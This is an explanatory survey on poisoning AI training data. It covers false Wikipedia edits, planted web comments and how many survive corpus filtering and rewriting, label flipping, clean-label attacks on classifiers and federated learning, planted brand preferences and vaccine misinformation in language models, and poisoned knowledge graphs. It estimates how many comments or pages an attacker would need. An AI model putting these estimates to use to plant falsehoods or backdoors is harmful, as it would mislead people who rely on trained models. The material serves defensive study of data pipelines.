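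That probably makes the old way of predicting an article's copying time useless for the new files, so the 6.5% doesn't apply to them. The estimate remains relevant to the widely used file of current articles, which the old program still produces. In the new files, a false edit that is live when the table refreshes could still get through, and with monthly snapshots it would stay in the newest version for longer. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records that the new files come with checksums, but a checksum only proves that a download matches the published file, even if that file contains the wrong year for the bridge.

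Timing matters only for edits that other editors would undo, because an edit they accept will be in every later snapshot. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied a group of volunteers who made 125 edits about animal welfare to 115 Wikipedia articles. The edits were factual, had sources and followed Wikipedia's rules, so this was advocacy, not poisoning, but it shows how people can make lasting changes to a knowledge base. Brazilek and colleagues then trained a small language model on 118 of these passages and 118 unrelated ones. In each of five runs, the ten documents with the most influence on the model's predictions about animal welfare all came from the volunteers' edits. Those edits made up half of the training set, so the result doesn't show how much they would matter among trillions of words. But a false edit with a plausible source could last in the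 same way, and measures against vandalism just before a snapshot wouldn't stop it.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training corpus. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, many of which let strangers add text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many public comments on web pages would end up in a training corpus.

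They detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl. On those pages, they replaced existing comments with poisoned question-and-answer pairs averaging about 38 words. They edited only stored copies, so no real website received a poisoned comment. They then ran the program that turns web pages into plain text for Dolma 3. It removes menus and other clutter, and sometimes comments too, but 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived.

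The last step was filtering. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let 28.8% of the pages through. Of those, 40.4% passed the filters for English, and of those, 47.1% passed a classifier that scores the quality of the text. Multiplying the three gives

$$0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 0.055,$$

so 5.5% survived filtering. The whole chain is then

$$p = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

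or about 0.13%. The paper also prints 0.15% in its introduction, without explaining the difference.

Graf and colleagues assume an attacker wants 250 documents retained, because Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with that many. If 0.13% of attempts survive, the attacker needs $250/0.00134 \approx 186{,}000$ attempts, and at 0.15%, about 167,000. But most of these attempts involve no comment at all, because the calculation starts from random web pages, and 96.6% of those have no detected comments. An attacker would skip those pages. About 4% of comments that are successfully posted survive ($0.719 \times 0.055$), so the attacker would need to post about 6,300 to have 250 retained.

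Poisoning a page's comments had little effect on whether the page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, compared with 5.5% for pages with poisoned ones, and Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and adding 38 words to a long travel blog hardly changes its score. An attacker's choice of page therefore matters more than the wording of the comment.

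An operator with a different pipeline can repeat the test without changing a live site by replacing some comments in a sample of stored pages with harmless marked sentences, running the usual extraction and filtering, and counting how many of the sentences remain. This gives the last two factors for that pipeline, which is better than reusing the 5.5%.

### How much depends on the pipeline

Graf and colleagues tested only the Dolma 3 pipeline, and other pipelines keep very different shares of the pages they process. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the filtering pipelines of three other public corpora and ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through them. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of the pages, C4's kept 15.3%, and DCLM's kept 0.2%. These figures are for ordinary pages, not for comments. If pages with comments passed at the same rate and the comments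 stayed in the text, the number of pages an attacker would have to try would change as follows.

| Pipeline | Share that passes extraction and filtering | Random pages to try for 250 retained documents |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.3% of pages | 48,000 |
| FineWeb | 8.7% of pages | 85,000 |
| Dolma 3 | 4.0% of comments | 186,000 |
| DCLM | 0.2% of pages | 3.7 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 70. A strict pipeline lowers exposure by discarding nearly everything, not by detecting poison. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the output of Poison Fountain, a service that supplies website owners with faulty text and code to feed to AI crawlers. C4's pipeline kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. The pipelines removed the text because its format resembles that of technical manuals, and FineWeb's pipeline removed an even larger share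 of genuine manuals.

The faulty code passed filtering at an even higher rate. The filters used for StarCoder2, a public code model, kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. When three people checked a sample of the faulty files by hand, they found errors in 66.5% of them. The filters check whether code looks well formed, not whether it works. The result applies only to code uploaded to public repositories, because StarCoder2's training data comes from there and not from web pages.

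In a rare check on real data from the same study, Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for eight web addresses that Reddit users had named as sources of such output. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses and nothing usable from the other five, partly because one blocked AI crawlers and another returned error messages. So the "copied" factor can be zero even for a page that somebody publishes for crawlers to find.

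One of the three addresses runs a crawler trap, which generates endless pages of nonsense to waste crawlers' time. The released FineWeb corpus covers two crawls that had captured 36 of the trap's pages, and Zhang and colleagues found one of those pages in the corpus. Their rebuilt pipeline keeps 3.0% of such pages, so about one should have survived ($36 \times 0.03 \approx 1$). A single page is thin evidence, but it suggests that this kind of simulation is roughly accurate. It also confirms that text planted by outsiders has already reached a published training corpus, though nonsense from a crawler trap is much less dangerous than a deliberate falsehood.

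### Why advertisements failed

Advertisers also put text on other people's pages, and automated exchanges sell the space to almost anyone. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text advertisements; 92.9% of the slots were empty. A web server sends the page with only a placeholder and a small program in the slot, and the advertisement appears when a reader's browser runs the program. Common Crawl stores the page as sent, without running the program.

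Some crawlers do run such programs, so the team fetched 10,000 pages again with one that behaves like a browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Only 5.6% contained readable text, and none of it came from an advertiser. The text was either stray program code or topic links that Google inserts when it has no ad to show. Browsers separate frames for other reasons, but the separation also blocks this route.

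The finding doesn't cover sponsored articles and advertisements that a publisher places on its own pages. Graf and colleagues left these out because the publisher has to approve each one. The need for approval makes them hard to use on thousands of sites, but a crawler would copy an approved sponsored article like any other text on the page.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which adds another factor to $p$. Graf and colleagues poisoned about 300 documents for each of four attack types and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

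Rewriting removed nearly all artificial text. Only 1.2% of the documents still contained a trigger followed by random characters, and only 1.0% contained a question repeated word for word. In documents with a harmful answer, the answer's content survived in 70.0% of cases, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3% of cases. A model told to paraphrase keeps the meaning of a fluent sentence, whether or not the sentence is true.

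For a developer who rewrites everything, the 186,000 pages in the calculation would become about 285,000 for a fluent claim and more than 15 million for random characters. Rewriting therefore protects well against crude backdoors and poorly against false statements. (Graf and colleagues chose false preferences for their own training experiments partly for this reason.)

### Whether an attacker could post that much

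Graf and colleagues estimate that automated commenting could reach between 100,000 and a million pages. Spammers have operated at a large scale for years, so the number of pages alone would not prevent an attack. But the estimate leaves out several obstacles, and nobody has tried the attack on real sites.

One of them is the comment form. The 3.4% covers all pages on which the team detected comments, including those where a stranger can't post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. Applying that share raises the number of random pages the attacker has to search from 186,000 to about 820,000. The number of comments needed stays at about 6,300, so the main effect is a longer search.

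Moderation and timing could matter more. The calculation adds comments to pages that a crawler has already copied. A real comment has to get past the site's spam filter and stay up until a crawler returns, which may take months or never happen. Nobody has measured what share of comments would stay up long enough or what share of pages crawlers would return to. If, say, half of the comments stayed up and crawlers returned to one page in five, the attacker would need ten times as many comments, or about 63,000. The team posted comments automatically on test copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comment systems, but they used its default settings and allowed anonymous comments. Many real sites have stricter settings.

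The target of 250 is also uncertain here. It comes from experiments with whole poisoned documents, whereas a retained comment is a few dozen words on an otherwise normal page, and 250 comments contain about 9,400 words in total. An attacker might need more comments to have the same effect.

Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than all of Wikipedia has in Dolma 3, but this comparison is a misleading measure of what an attacker could achieve. Common Crawl contains billions of pages, so an attacker would have to comment on all of the tens of millions of pages that have comments to reach that share. The Common Crawl figure is also a share of pages before filtering, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of the finished corpus. A smaller attack is more worrying because a spam network or a government could realistically post a few thousand or tens of thousands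 of comments over several months. Much of the doubt is about how many would stay up.

### Open pipelines and smaller languages

Developers of open corpora such as Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb publish their sources and filtering programs, so an attacker can run the same programs to find out in advance what would pass. Graf and colleagues tried a version of this by having a language model rewrite poisoned comments over several rounds, with feedback about which ones had survived. The survival rate did not improve significantly. This fits the finding that the filters evaluate the page rather than the comment. It also means that the attacker would gain more from choosing the right pages, a strategy the team didn't test.

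Keeping a pipeline secret offers limited protection, because companies with private pipelines may draw on many of the same public pages. Secrecy also hinders defenders, because nobody outside the company can search a private corpus for suspect pages. Zhang and colleagues could find the nonsense page in FineWeb only because that corpus is public.

Smaller languages may be easier to poison because they have less text, so the same amount of poison makes up a larger share of it. If a corpus has a billion documents in English and a million in another language, 250 poisoned documents are 0.000025% of the first and 0.025% of the second. The larger share makes it easier to outweigh true statements with false ones. It doesn't help with an attack that needs a fixed number of documents whatever the size of the corpus, as Souly and colleagues report for their backdoors.

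Most of the Wikipedias that Carlini and colleagues examined were easier to poison than the English one, and multilingual training sets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Small communities may also have fewer people to notice a false edit. There are no figures for comments in other languages, because the pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested discards pages that aren't in English. A developer who trains a model for Slovak or Swahili can't use the 0.13% figure and would have to measure each stage on pages in that language.

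## Data poisoning that lowers accuracy: wrong labels and disguised samples

The damage from poisoned training examples depends on how they move the model's decision boundary, the line where its answer changes from one class to another. The simplest way to move this boundary is label flipping, in which the attacker gives existing examples wrong labels and changes nothing else. Meng and colleagues call this the most common form of data poisoning. It needs no special skill, and anyone who labels data for others can do it.

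### A boundary between cars and trucks

Suppose a roadside microphone has to tell cars from trucks by a single loudness score. Its training set holds ten cars, with scores of 51, 53, 55 and so on up to 69, and ten trucks, from 71 to 89. The classifier averages each class, which gives 60 and 80, and puts the boundary midway between them:

$$b = \frac{m_{\text{car}} + m_{\text{truck}}}{2} = \frac{60 + 80}{2} = 70.$$

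It takes anything louder than 70 for a truck, and gets all twenty recordings right.

An attacker now relabels the two quietest trucks, at 71 and 73, as cars. The car average rises to $(600+144)/12 = 62$ and the truck average to $(800-144)/8 = 82$, so the boundary moves to 72. The truck at 71 is now misclassified as a car. A poisoning rate of 10% has raised the error rate, measured against the true labels, from zero to 5% (1 in 20).

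A careless annotator might also get two labels wrong, but by calling one truck a car and one car a truck. Each class still has ten recordings and the total loudness is unchanged, so the two averages still add up to 140 and the boundary stays at 70, whichever two recordings the annotator mixed up.

An attacker who can add recordings has more freedom. Two fake recordings labelled "car", each with a score of 150, raise the car average to 75 and the boundary to 77.5. The classifier then mislabels four of the ten trucks, for an overall error rate of 20%. If the operator rejects scores above 90, two fakes at 90 move the boundary only to 72.5, and the error rate is 5% again.

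### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Random mistakes rarely cancel this neatly in real data, where classes differ in size and people confuse some pairs more than others. But something similar happens in larger models. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, consider a classifier with one row of weights $W_j$ for each class $j$. Its gradient is

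$$\nabla_{W_j} L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(p_j^{(n)} - T_{jn}\big)\,x^{(n)},$$

where $x^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th example, $p_j^{(n)}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$, and $T_{jn}$ is 1 if the example's label is $j$ and 0 otherwise. Flipping a label from "truck" to "car" changes two of the $T$ values. The next training step then pushes the truck weights away from that recording and the car weights towards it. Random flips partly cancel here too, so a large network with plenty of correct examples can usually still learn the main pattern. (If it trains for long enough, it may memorise the wrong labels as well.)

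Flipping chosen labels does more harm than flipping random ones because the effects on the model add up. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi simulated an attacker who picks, at each step, the flips that turn the gradient furthest from the direction it would take without the attack. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, these flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and flipping 5% of the labels was enough to do damage. The attack also worked when the server combined updates by taking their median or an average that left out extreme values, because each poisoned update came from a real image with a permitted label and so didn't look extreme.

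This attacker, like the one in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, could watch the model and adapt during training, so someone who only sells a labelled dataset would probably do less harm with the same number of flipped labels. The models were also small, and the largest was a two-layer network.

At the same overall share of flipped labels, the attack was often more damaging when the attacker had access to more of the data. For example, an annotator who labels half of the examples and flips a tenth of those labels changes 5% of the total, as does one who labels a tenth and flips half. But the first has five times as many examples to choose from. An operator should therefore know how much of the data each contributor can access, as well as how many mistakes each one makes.

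### How much accuracy is lost

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared how randomly flipped labels affect three older types of classifier. They trained each on 8,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and on 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST (small clothing pictures), with 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels flipped. Two linear models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, lost 1.9 to 7.05 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote, lost at most 0.75 points, perhaps because the trees learn different mistakes and outvote each other. Each setting was run only once and tested on 2,000 images, so differences of about a point mean little.

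When several models are almost equally accurate on clean data, an operator could choose the one that tolerates wrong labels best. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) suggests this after finding that eight of ten models reached about 96% accuracy or more.

In joint training, more malicious participants don't always do more damage. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, had ten participants retrain the last layer of a network that already recognised ten kinds of sketch. The malicious ones relabelled all their circles as donuts. With five malicious participants, the model misclassified 0.6% of circles, the same as with none, but with a different group of three, it misclassified 12.6%. The five held 21.4% of the training circles, while the three held 64.3%. Averaging the updates is roughly like training on everyone's pooled data, so most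 circles need the wrong label before it becomes the more likely output. Each setting was run only once, and the starting model had already trained on about 80% of the test images, which may make its classifications of those images harder to change.

The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) also cites evidence that averaging can dilute flipped labels until they do little harm. But *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) found severe damage in a network where errors spread from node to node. Average accuracy fell to 53.1%, close to random guessing, when the attacker flipped every label at the 70 most accurate nodes, though a real attacker may not know which nodes those are.

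The damage can also increase suddenly as more labels are changed. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a classifier that separates network attacks from harmless traffic. The classifier still detected every attack with 5% or 10% of the attack labels changed to "harmless", but it missed 38.7% of attacks with 15% changed.

The smallest effective poisoning rate comes from an attack on a traffic-noise classifier. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars in a set of about 9,600 recordings, a rate of 0.5%. The model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. But the training set had only about 182 truck recordings, so the attack corrupted 26% of that class. Dahme also reports a test with 192 relabelled truck recordings, more than the training set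 contained, so these figures need confirmation.

| Study | Model and data | Labels flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer | Logistic regression, digits | 5%, 10%, 20% of all, at random | Accuracy down 2.40, 4.15, 7.05 points from 90.05% |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Linear support vector machine, clothing | 5%, 10%, 20% of all, at random | Accuracy down 5.15, 6.60, 6.00 points from 76.65% |
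| Khan and Abusaqer | Random forest, digits | 5%, 10%, 20% of all, at random | Accuracy down 0.55, 0.35, 0.75 points from 94.75% |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | Pretrained image network, sketches, joint training | 21.4%, 64.3%, 100% of circles | Accuracy down 0, 1.14, 9.70 points from 97.62% |
| *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* | Quantum classifier, network traffic | 5%, 10%, 15% of attack labels | 0%, 0%, 38.7% of attacks missed |
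| Dahme | Small neural network, traffic noise | 0.5%, 1% of all, only trucks | Accuracy down 0, 0.2 points from 87.6%; 95.7%, 94.9% of trucks misread |
| *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* | Joint training between vehicles | All labels at the 70 best nodes | Accuracy falls to 53.1% |

These rates are hard to compare because they are shares of different things. When Perifanis and Pavlidis made five participants malicious, the poison came from 50% of the participants and affected 21.4% of the circles, but only 2.4% of all training examples. The results also measure different things. In the same experiment, overall accuracy fell by only 1.14 points, but the model misclassified one circle in eight.

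Class sizes and starting models also matter. Dahme flipped the labels on about a quarter of the trucks, and the model then missed nearly all trucks. Perifanis and Pavlidis flipped a fifth of the circles and saw no loss. In Dahme's recordings, cars outnumber trucks by about thirty to one, so "car" is already the likelier answer when a recording is ambiguous. The sketch classes were closer in size, and the network had first learned them from clean data. An operator can get a better estimate for a particular system by flipping labels in a copy of its own training data and retraining.

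None of these figures applies directly to language models. Pretraining has no labels to flip, and the nearest equivalent is a false statement in the text, which may leave general accuracy unchanged. Post-training uses ratings, which an attacker can reverse. Text classifiers such as spam filters train on labels and are open to the same attack as image classifiers, but they may tolerate wrong labels much better or worse.

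In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Based Data Poisoning Attacks Defense*, Peng, Xing and colleagues (2024) studied poisoning attacks on semantic communication and defences against them. Their work also covers poisoned samples with correct labels.

### Correct labels, disguised samples

Guo and colleagues note that flipped labels are easier to detect because they no longer fit the data. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker keeps the labels correct and instead chooses or slightly alters the samples.

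Correctly labeled examples can also cause errors in the loudness classifier. Suppose the attacker wants it to classify the truck with a score of 71 as a car. The attacker contributes three recordings of unusually loud cars, each with a score of 69 and the right label. The car average rises to $807/13 \approx 62.08$ and the boundary to 71.04. The classifier now labels the truck as a car but still gets the other nineteen original recordings right. A reviewer who listened to the three new recordings would find nothing wrong with them.

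A deep network's boundary can bend around a single target, so the attacker doesn't have to shift all of it. The attacker solves the optimisation problem given earlier for a targeted error, but also limits how much each poisoned example changes. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) writes this limit as $\|\Delta_i\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change to poisoned example $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is small enough that nobody notices it. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a certain photograph of a dog as a cat. The poisoned examples are then cat pictures from the training set, slightly altered and still labelled "cat".

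One way to find such changes is feature collision, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists among the clean-label attacks. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to separate the classes. The attacker adjusts a few cat pictures until their features resemble the dog's. The network learns from these pictures to associate such features with cats, so it classifies the dog as a cat too. To a person checking the training set, the adjusted pictures still look like correctly labeled cats.

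Early clean-label attacks needed little poisoned data. The attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) succeeded against its chosen target more than half of the time with 1% of the training set poisoned, even though the attacker didn't know the details of the network. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended clean-label attacks to networks trained from scratch, which are harder to attack because their features change during training.

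The attack also works in joint training. *Clean label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT* reports that it is highly likely to succeed with 1% of the data poisoned if the attacker waits until the model has almost finished learning. The poisoned images had an average signal-to-noise ratio above 60 decibels. For ordinary images with 256 brightness levels, that means a typical change of about a quarter of one level per pixel, far too little for a person to see.

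An attack's success against one photograph may overstate its danger to a system in use. *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (2024) points out that a camera sees a stop sign from different distances and angles and against different backgrounds. An attack on a real sign has to work for most of those views.

### Poison and defence in semantic communication

In multi-user semantic communication, many devices jointly train one decoder without sharing their data, so the server can't inspect the samples behind an update. Meng and colleagues credit Peng and colleagues with a targeted clean-label attack on this arrangement. The attacker selects some training samples and, without changing their labels, alters them slightly to resemble the instances the attacker wants misclassified. The decoder then misclassifies those instances.

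Peng and colleagues' framework, DPAD-MUSC, treats attacker and defender as players in a game. For each type of attack, a program learns by trial and error which strategy does the most damage while avoiding detection. A generative model then produces poisoned samples that follow this strategy, and a detector trains on them to recognise poison and keep it out of the decoder's training data.

In simulations over a noisy channel, the learned strategies lowered accuracy more and evaded detection more often. On three widely used image datasets, the defence gave higher accuracy than five existing methods. This ranking doesn't measure how much an attack would reduce accuracy or how much of the loss the defence would restore. Accuracy is also a weak test of protection against targeted poison, because an attack that changes only a few instances hardly affects it. The detector learns from attacks that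 the framework generated, so it may do worse against attacks designed differently.

### What an operator would see

Meng and colleagues list slower convergence among the effects of data poisoning: training needs more rounds to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a two-class model starts by giving both classes equal probability, and a random share $q$ of the labels in each class is wrong. The wrong examples cancel part of the effect of the right ones, so the first training step is only $1-2q$ times its normal length, or 80% of it when a tenth of the labels are wrong. But slow training has many causes other than poisoning, such as participants with very different data.

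A more specific sign is a rise in errors within one class. When every participant in the sketch experiment relabelled circles as donuts, overall accuracy fell from 97.62% to 87.92%. Circles made up a tenth of the test set, and the model misclassified 97.8% of them, so this one class accounts for nearly all of the drop. The overall figure alone could be mistaken for a general decline, but a table of errors by class would show that the errors were concentrated in circles.

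Some changes even look like improvements. As the intrusion detector learned to classify more traffic as harmless, it raised fewer false alarms but let real attacks through. An operator who notices a sudden fall in alarms should check whether the detector still catches known attacks.

In joint training, participants' updates may also disagree. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured this with FLTrust, in which the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and scores each update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update. In label-flipping runs with both honest and malicious participants, the honest ones averaged scores of about 0.39 to 0.43 and the malicious ones 0.23 to 0.29. When three participants were malicious, giving low-scoring updates less weight cut the share of misread circles from 12.6% to 0.8%. An honest participant with unusual data can also get a low score,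 so a low score doesn't prove an attack.

Poisoned updates don't stand out when every participant has the same poisoned data. When all ten participants were malicious, FLTrust had no honest updates to favour, and the model misclassified 97.8% of circles with or without it. This could happen without a conspiracy if every participant bought labels from the same dishonest supplier.

Overall accuracy can also stay normal when the poisoned class is rare. If a class makes up a share $\beta$ of the test set and the attack harms no other class, then, as Dahme points out,

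$$\Delta\text{Acc} \le \beta.$$

Trucks were 2.7% of Dahme's recordings, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose at most 2.7 points of accuracy, which an operator could mistake for normal variation between training runs. A model that labeled every recording "car" would score about 84% on the same data, three points below the working classifier. Clean-label poison aimed at a single photograph is even harder to notice, because overall and per-class accuracy can stay the same.

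A test set drawn from the same knowledge base may hide the damage. Annotators who relabelled circles as donuts in the training data may have done the same in the test data, so the evaluation would count the model's mistakes as correct answers. Only test examples labelled by an independent source would reveal the error.

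## False facts in a shared base and the truth of the answers

An attacker who plants a false statement in a language model's training text wants the model to repeat it to anyone who raises the subject. The attack needs no trigger, and the model otherwise works normally, so the attack damages the authenticity of its answers. A poisoned classifier's mistakes can be found by checking its outputs against trustworthy labels, if they exist. The false statement is harder to find because few tests cover it.

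### How repetition raises a claim's probability

A language model learns facts only as a side effect of learning to predict text. Suppose its training text contains sentences that begin "The bridge opened in", of which $n$ continue with the right year and $m$ with a false one. If the model gives the false year a probability of $q$ and the right year $1-q$, its total loss on these sentences is

$$L(q) = -m\log q - n\log(1-q),$$

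which is lowest at

$$q = \frac{m}{n+m}.$$

Ideal training therefore reproduces the proportions in the text. With 50 correct sentences and 10 false ones, the false year gets a probability of one in six. A chatbot that always picks the likeliest year would answer correctly. One that picks answers at random according to their probabilities would be wrong about one time in six. If the attacker adds 60 false sentences instead of 10, the probability of the false year rises to 55%, and both chatbots would usually be wrong.

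This formula includes the number of true sentences on the same subject, but not the size of the whole corpus. If a corpus mentions an obscure bridge three times, four false sentences are enough to outweigh the truth, but a false claim about the Eiffel Tower would have to outweigh many thousands of correct statements.

Real models depart from the formula in several ways. A model uses the same parameters for many sentences, so training on a claim in one wording also makes it more probable in others. But a model may not retain a statement that appears only a few times in its training data. It can also learn that forum comments and encyclopedia articles tend to continue differently, so the year it gives may depend on how the question is phrased.

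### Planted preferences in models of five sizes

Graf and colleagues measured this effect by training models from scratch on web text that contained planted opinions. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 questions and answers about each pair. Every answer favoured the first company in the pair, for reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 of each 60 into the training text and kept the other 20 for testing. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads.

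For each test question, the team compared the probability of an answer that favoured, for example, Citroen with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no overall preference. The largest model scored 52.5% when trained on clean text and 71.5% with 0.1% poison, a shift of 19.0 points toward the attacker's choice. The test questions were not in the training text, so the model had learned a general preference and not just memorised sentences.

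The team then gave all the models the same clean instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations. The shift in the largest model shrank to 2.6 points.

The table shows some of the results. The amounts of poison are estimates based on the length of the training runs, which used about 40 tokens per parameter.

| Model size (parameters) | Poisoning rate | Poison tokens | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
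|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
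| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before tuning, the shift follows the amount of poison more closely than the poisoning rate. The smallest model at 0.1% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% were both trained on a little under 3 million poison tokens, and they shifted by similar amounts. Beyond about 5 million tokens, more poison made hardly any difference. This matches what Souly and colleagues report for backdoors, but Graf and colleagues didn't design their experiment to separate amount from rate, and the pattern may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

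The number of comments an attacker would have to post depends on whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the corpus determines the effect. A poisoned comment of about 38 words is roughly 50 tokens long, so 280,000 tokens correspond to about 5,600 comments in the finished corpus. If 4% of posted comments survive extraction and filtering, as in the Dolma 3 pipeline, an attacker would have to post about 140,000. If the share matters instead, even 0.001% of a trillion-token corpus is 10 million tokens, or 200,000 surviving comments, and the attacker would have to post 5 million. Both numbers are far above the 6,300 comments that would place 250 poisoned documents. The experiment also repeated each of its 40 texts about 26,000 times in the largest model's training text at the 0.1% rate, which a developer who looked for repeated passages would notice.

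The format of the poison made little difference before tuning. The team tried it as a chat transcript, as text marked "Q" and "A", and as plain text without labels, and at 0.1% each version moved the largest model by 18 to 19 points. After tuning, the labelled versions left a shift of 2.2 to 2.6 points and the plain text left none. Each pair of names had only 20 test questions, so shifts of two or three points could be due to chance.

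Clean tuning may not reliably remove planted beliefs. Graf and colleagues took their design from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which reports that preferences planted at a rate of 0.1% measurably survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different post-training, which may explain why their results differ. A preference between car makers also differs from a factual claim because it has no correct answer. Example conversations may teach a model to give balanced replies to "which is better" questions, which would weaken a planted preference but would not correct a false date.

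### Medical falsehoods that standard tests missed

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues tested how plainly false and potentially harmful claims in training data affect a model's answers. They trained models on an altered copy of the Pile, a public training corpus. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. A language model wrote the 2,000 false articles for five US dollars. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%.

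The five dollars paid only for writing the articles. The researchers put them directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would need a crawler to copy them and a data pipeline to keep them. If crawlers copied every page and the pipeline kept 8.7% of them, as FineWeb's did with ordinary pages, the attacker would have to publish about 23,000 articles to place 2,000. Publishing that many would still be cheap for someone who owns the websites. The attacker may not even need to own one, because about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, as Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

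The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, says the most popular open-source tests for medical models could not detect the poisoning. We would expect this from the limit on accuracy loss for rare classes described earlier. If 20 of a test's 1,000 questions are about vaccines and poisoning makes the model get an additional 5% of those wrong, its total score drops by one question.

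A rise of 4.8% is modest, and clean models give harmful answers too, so to detect poisoning an operator needs to ask many questions on the suspect subject and compare the answers with those of a model not trained on the suspect data.

The team also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph. The graph lists accepted relations between medical concepts, and the defence flags answers whose claims don't match them. It needs no access to the model's parameters and runs on ordinary consumer hardware. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi and colleagues also give its F1 score, 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flagged answers that were harmful. The two figures imply that about 80% of the flagged answers were harmful and the rest were false alarms. In everyday use, where harmful answers are probably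 rarer than in the test, a larger share of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

An attacker can also plant a medical falsehood by changing a model's weights directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted incorrect biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A graph check could catch these errors too, since it tests only the output. But it depends on the graph being correct, and many biomedical graphs are built from sources that outsiders can add to.

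### False entries in knowledge graphs

Systems that reason over a knowledge graph usually turn each question into a vector and return the entities whose vectors are closest to it. In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) attacked such systems by adding false facts to the graph before training. One of their graphs held 5.6 million medical facts about 85,000 entities. The attackers knew half of the graph and the general type of vector the system used, but not the system's trained parameters.

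In one test, the attackers wanted the system to suggest throat lozenges as the treatment for any illness that involves a sore throat. A clean system put lozenges among its top five answers to 10% of these questions. That rose to 86% after the attackers added false facts to the graph. It reached 97% when they also planted misleading details that users included in their questions, so that figure overstates the effect of poisoning the graph alone. In the other tests of this kind, on medical diagnosis, computer security and general knowledge, false facts alone brought the attackers' answer into the top five for 37% to 62% of the targeted questions. Performance on questions that were not targeted fell by at most 5 points.

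Xi and colleagues call this a backdoor because every affected question contains the same pattern. The pattern is the subject of the question, so a patient who asks about a sore throat gets a wrong answer even though nobody has planted a trigger in the input.

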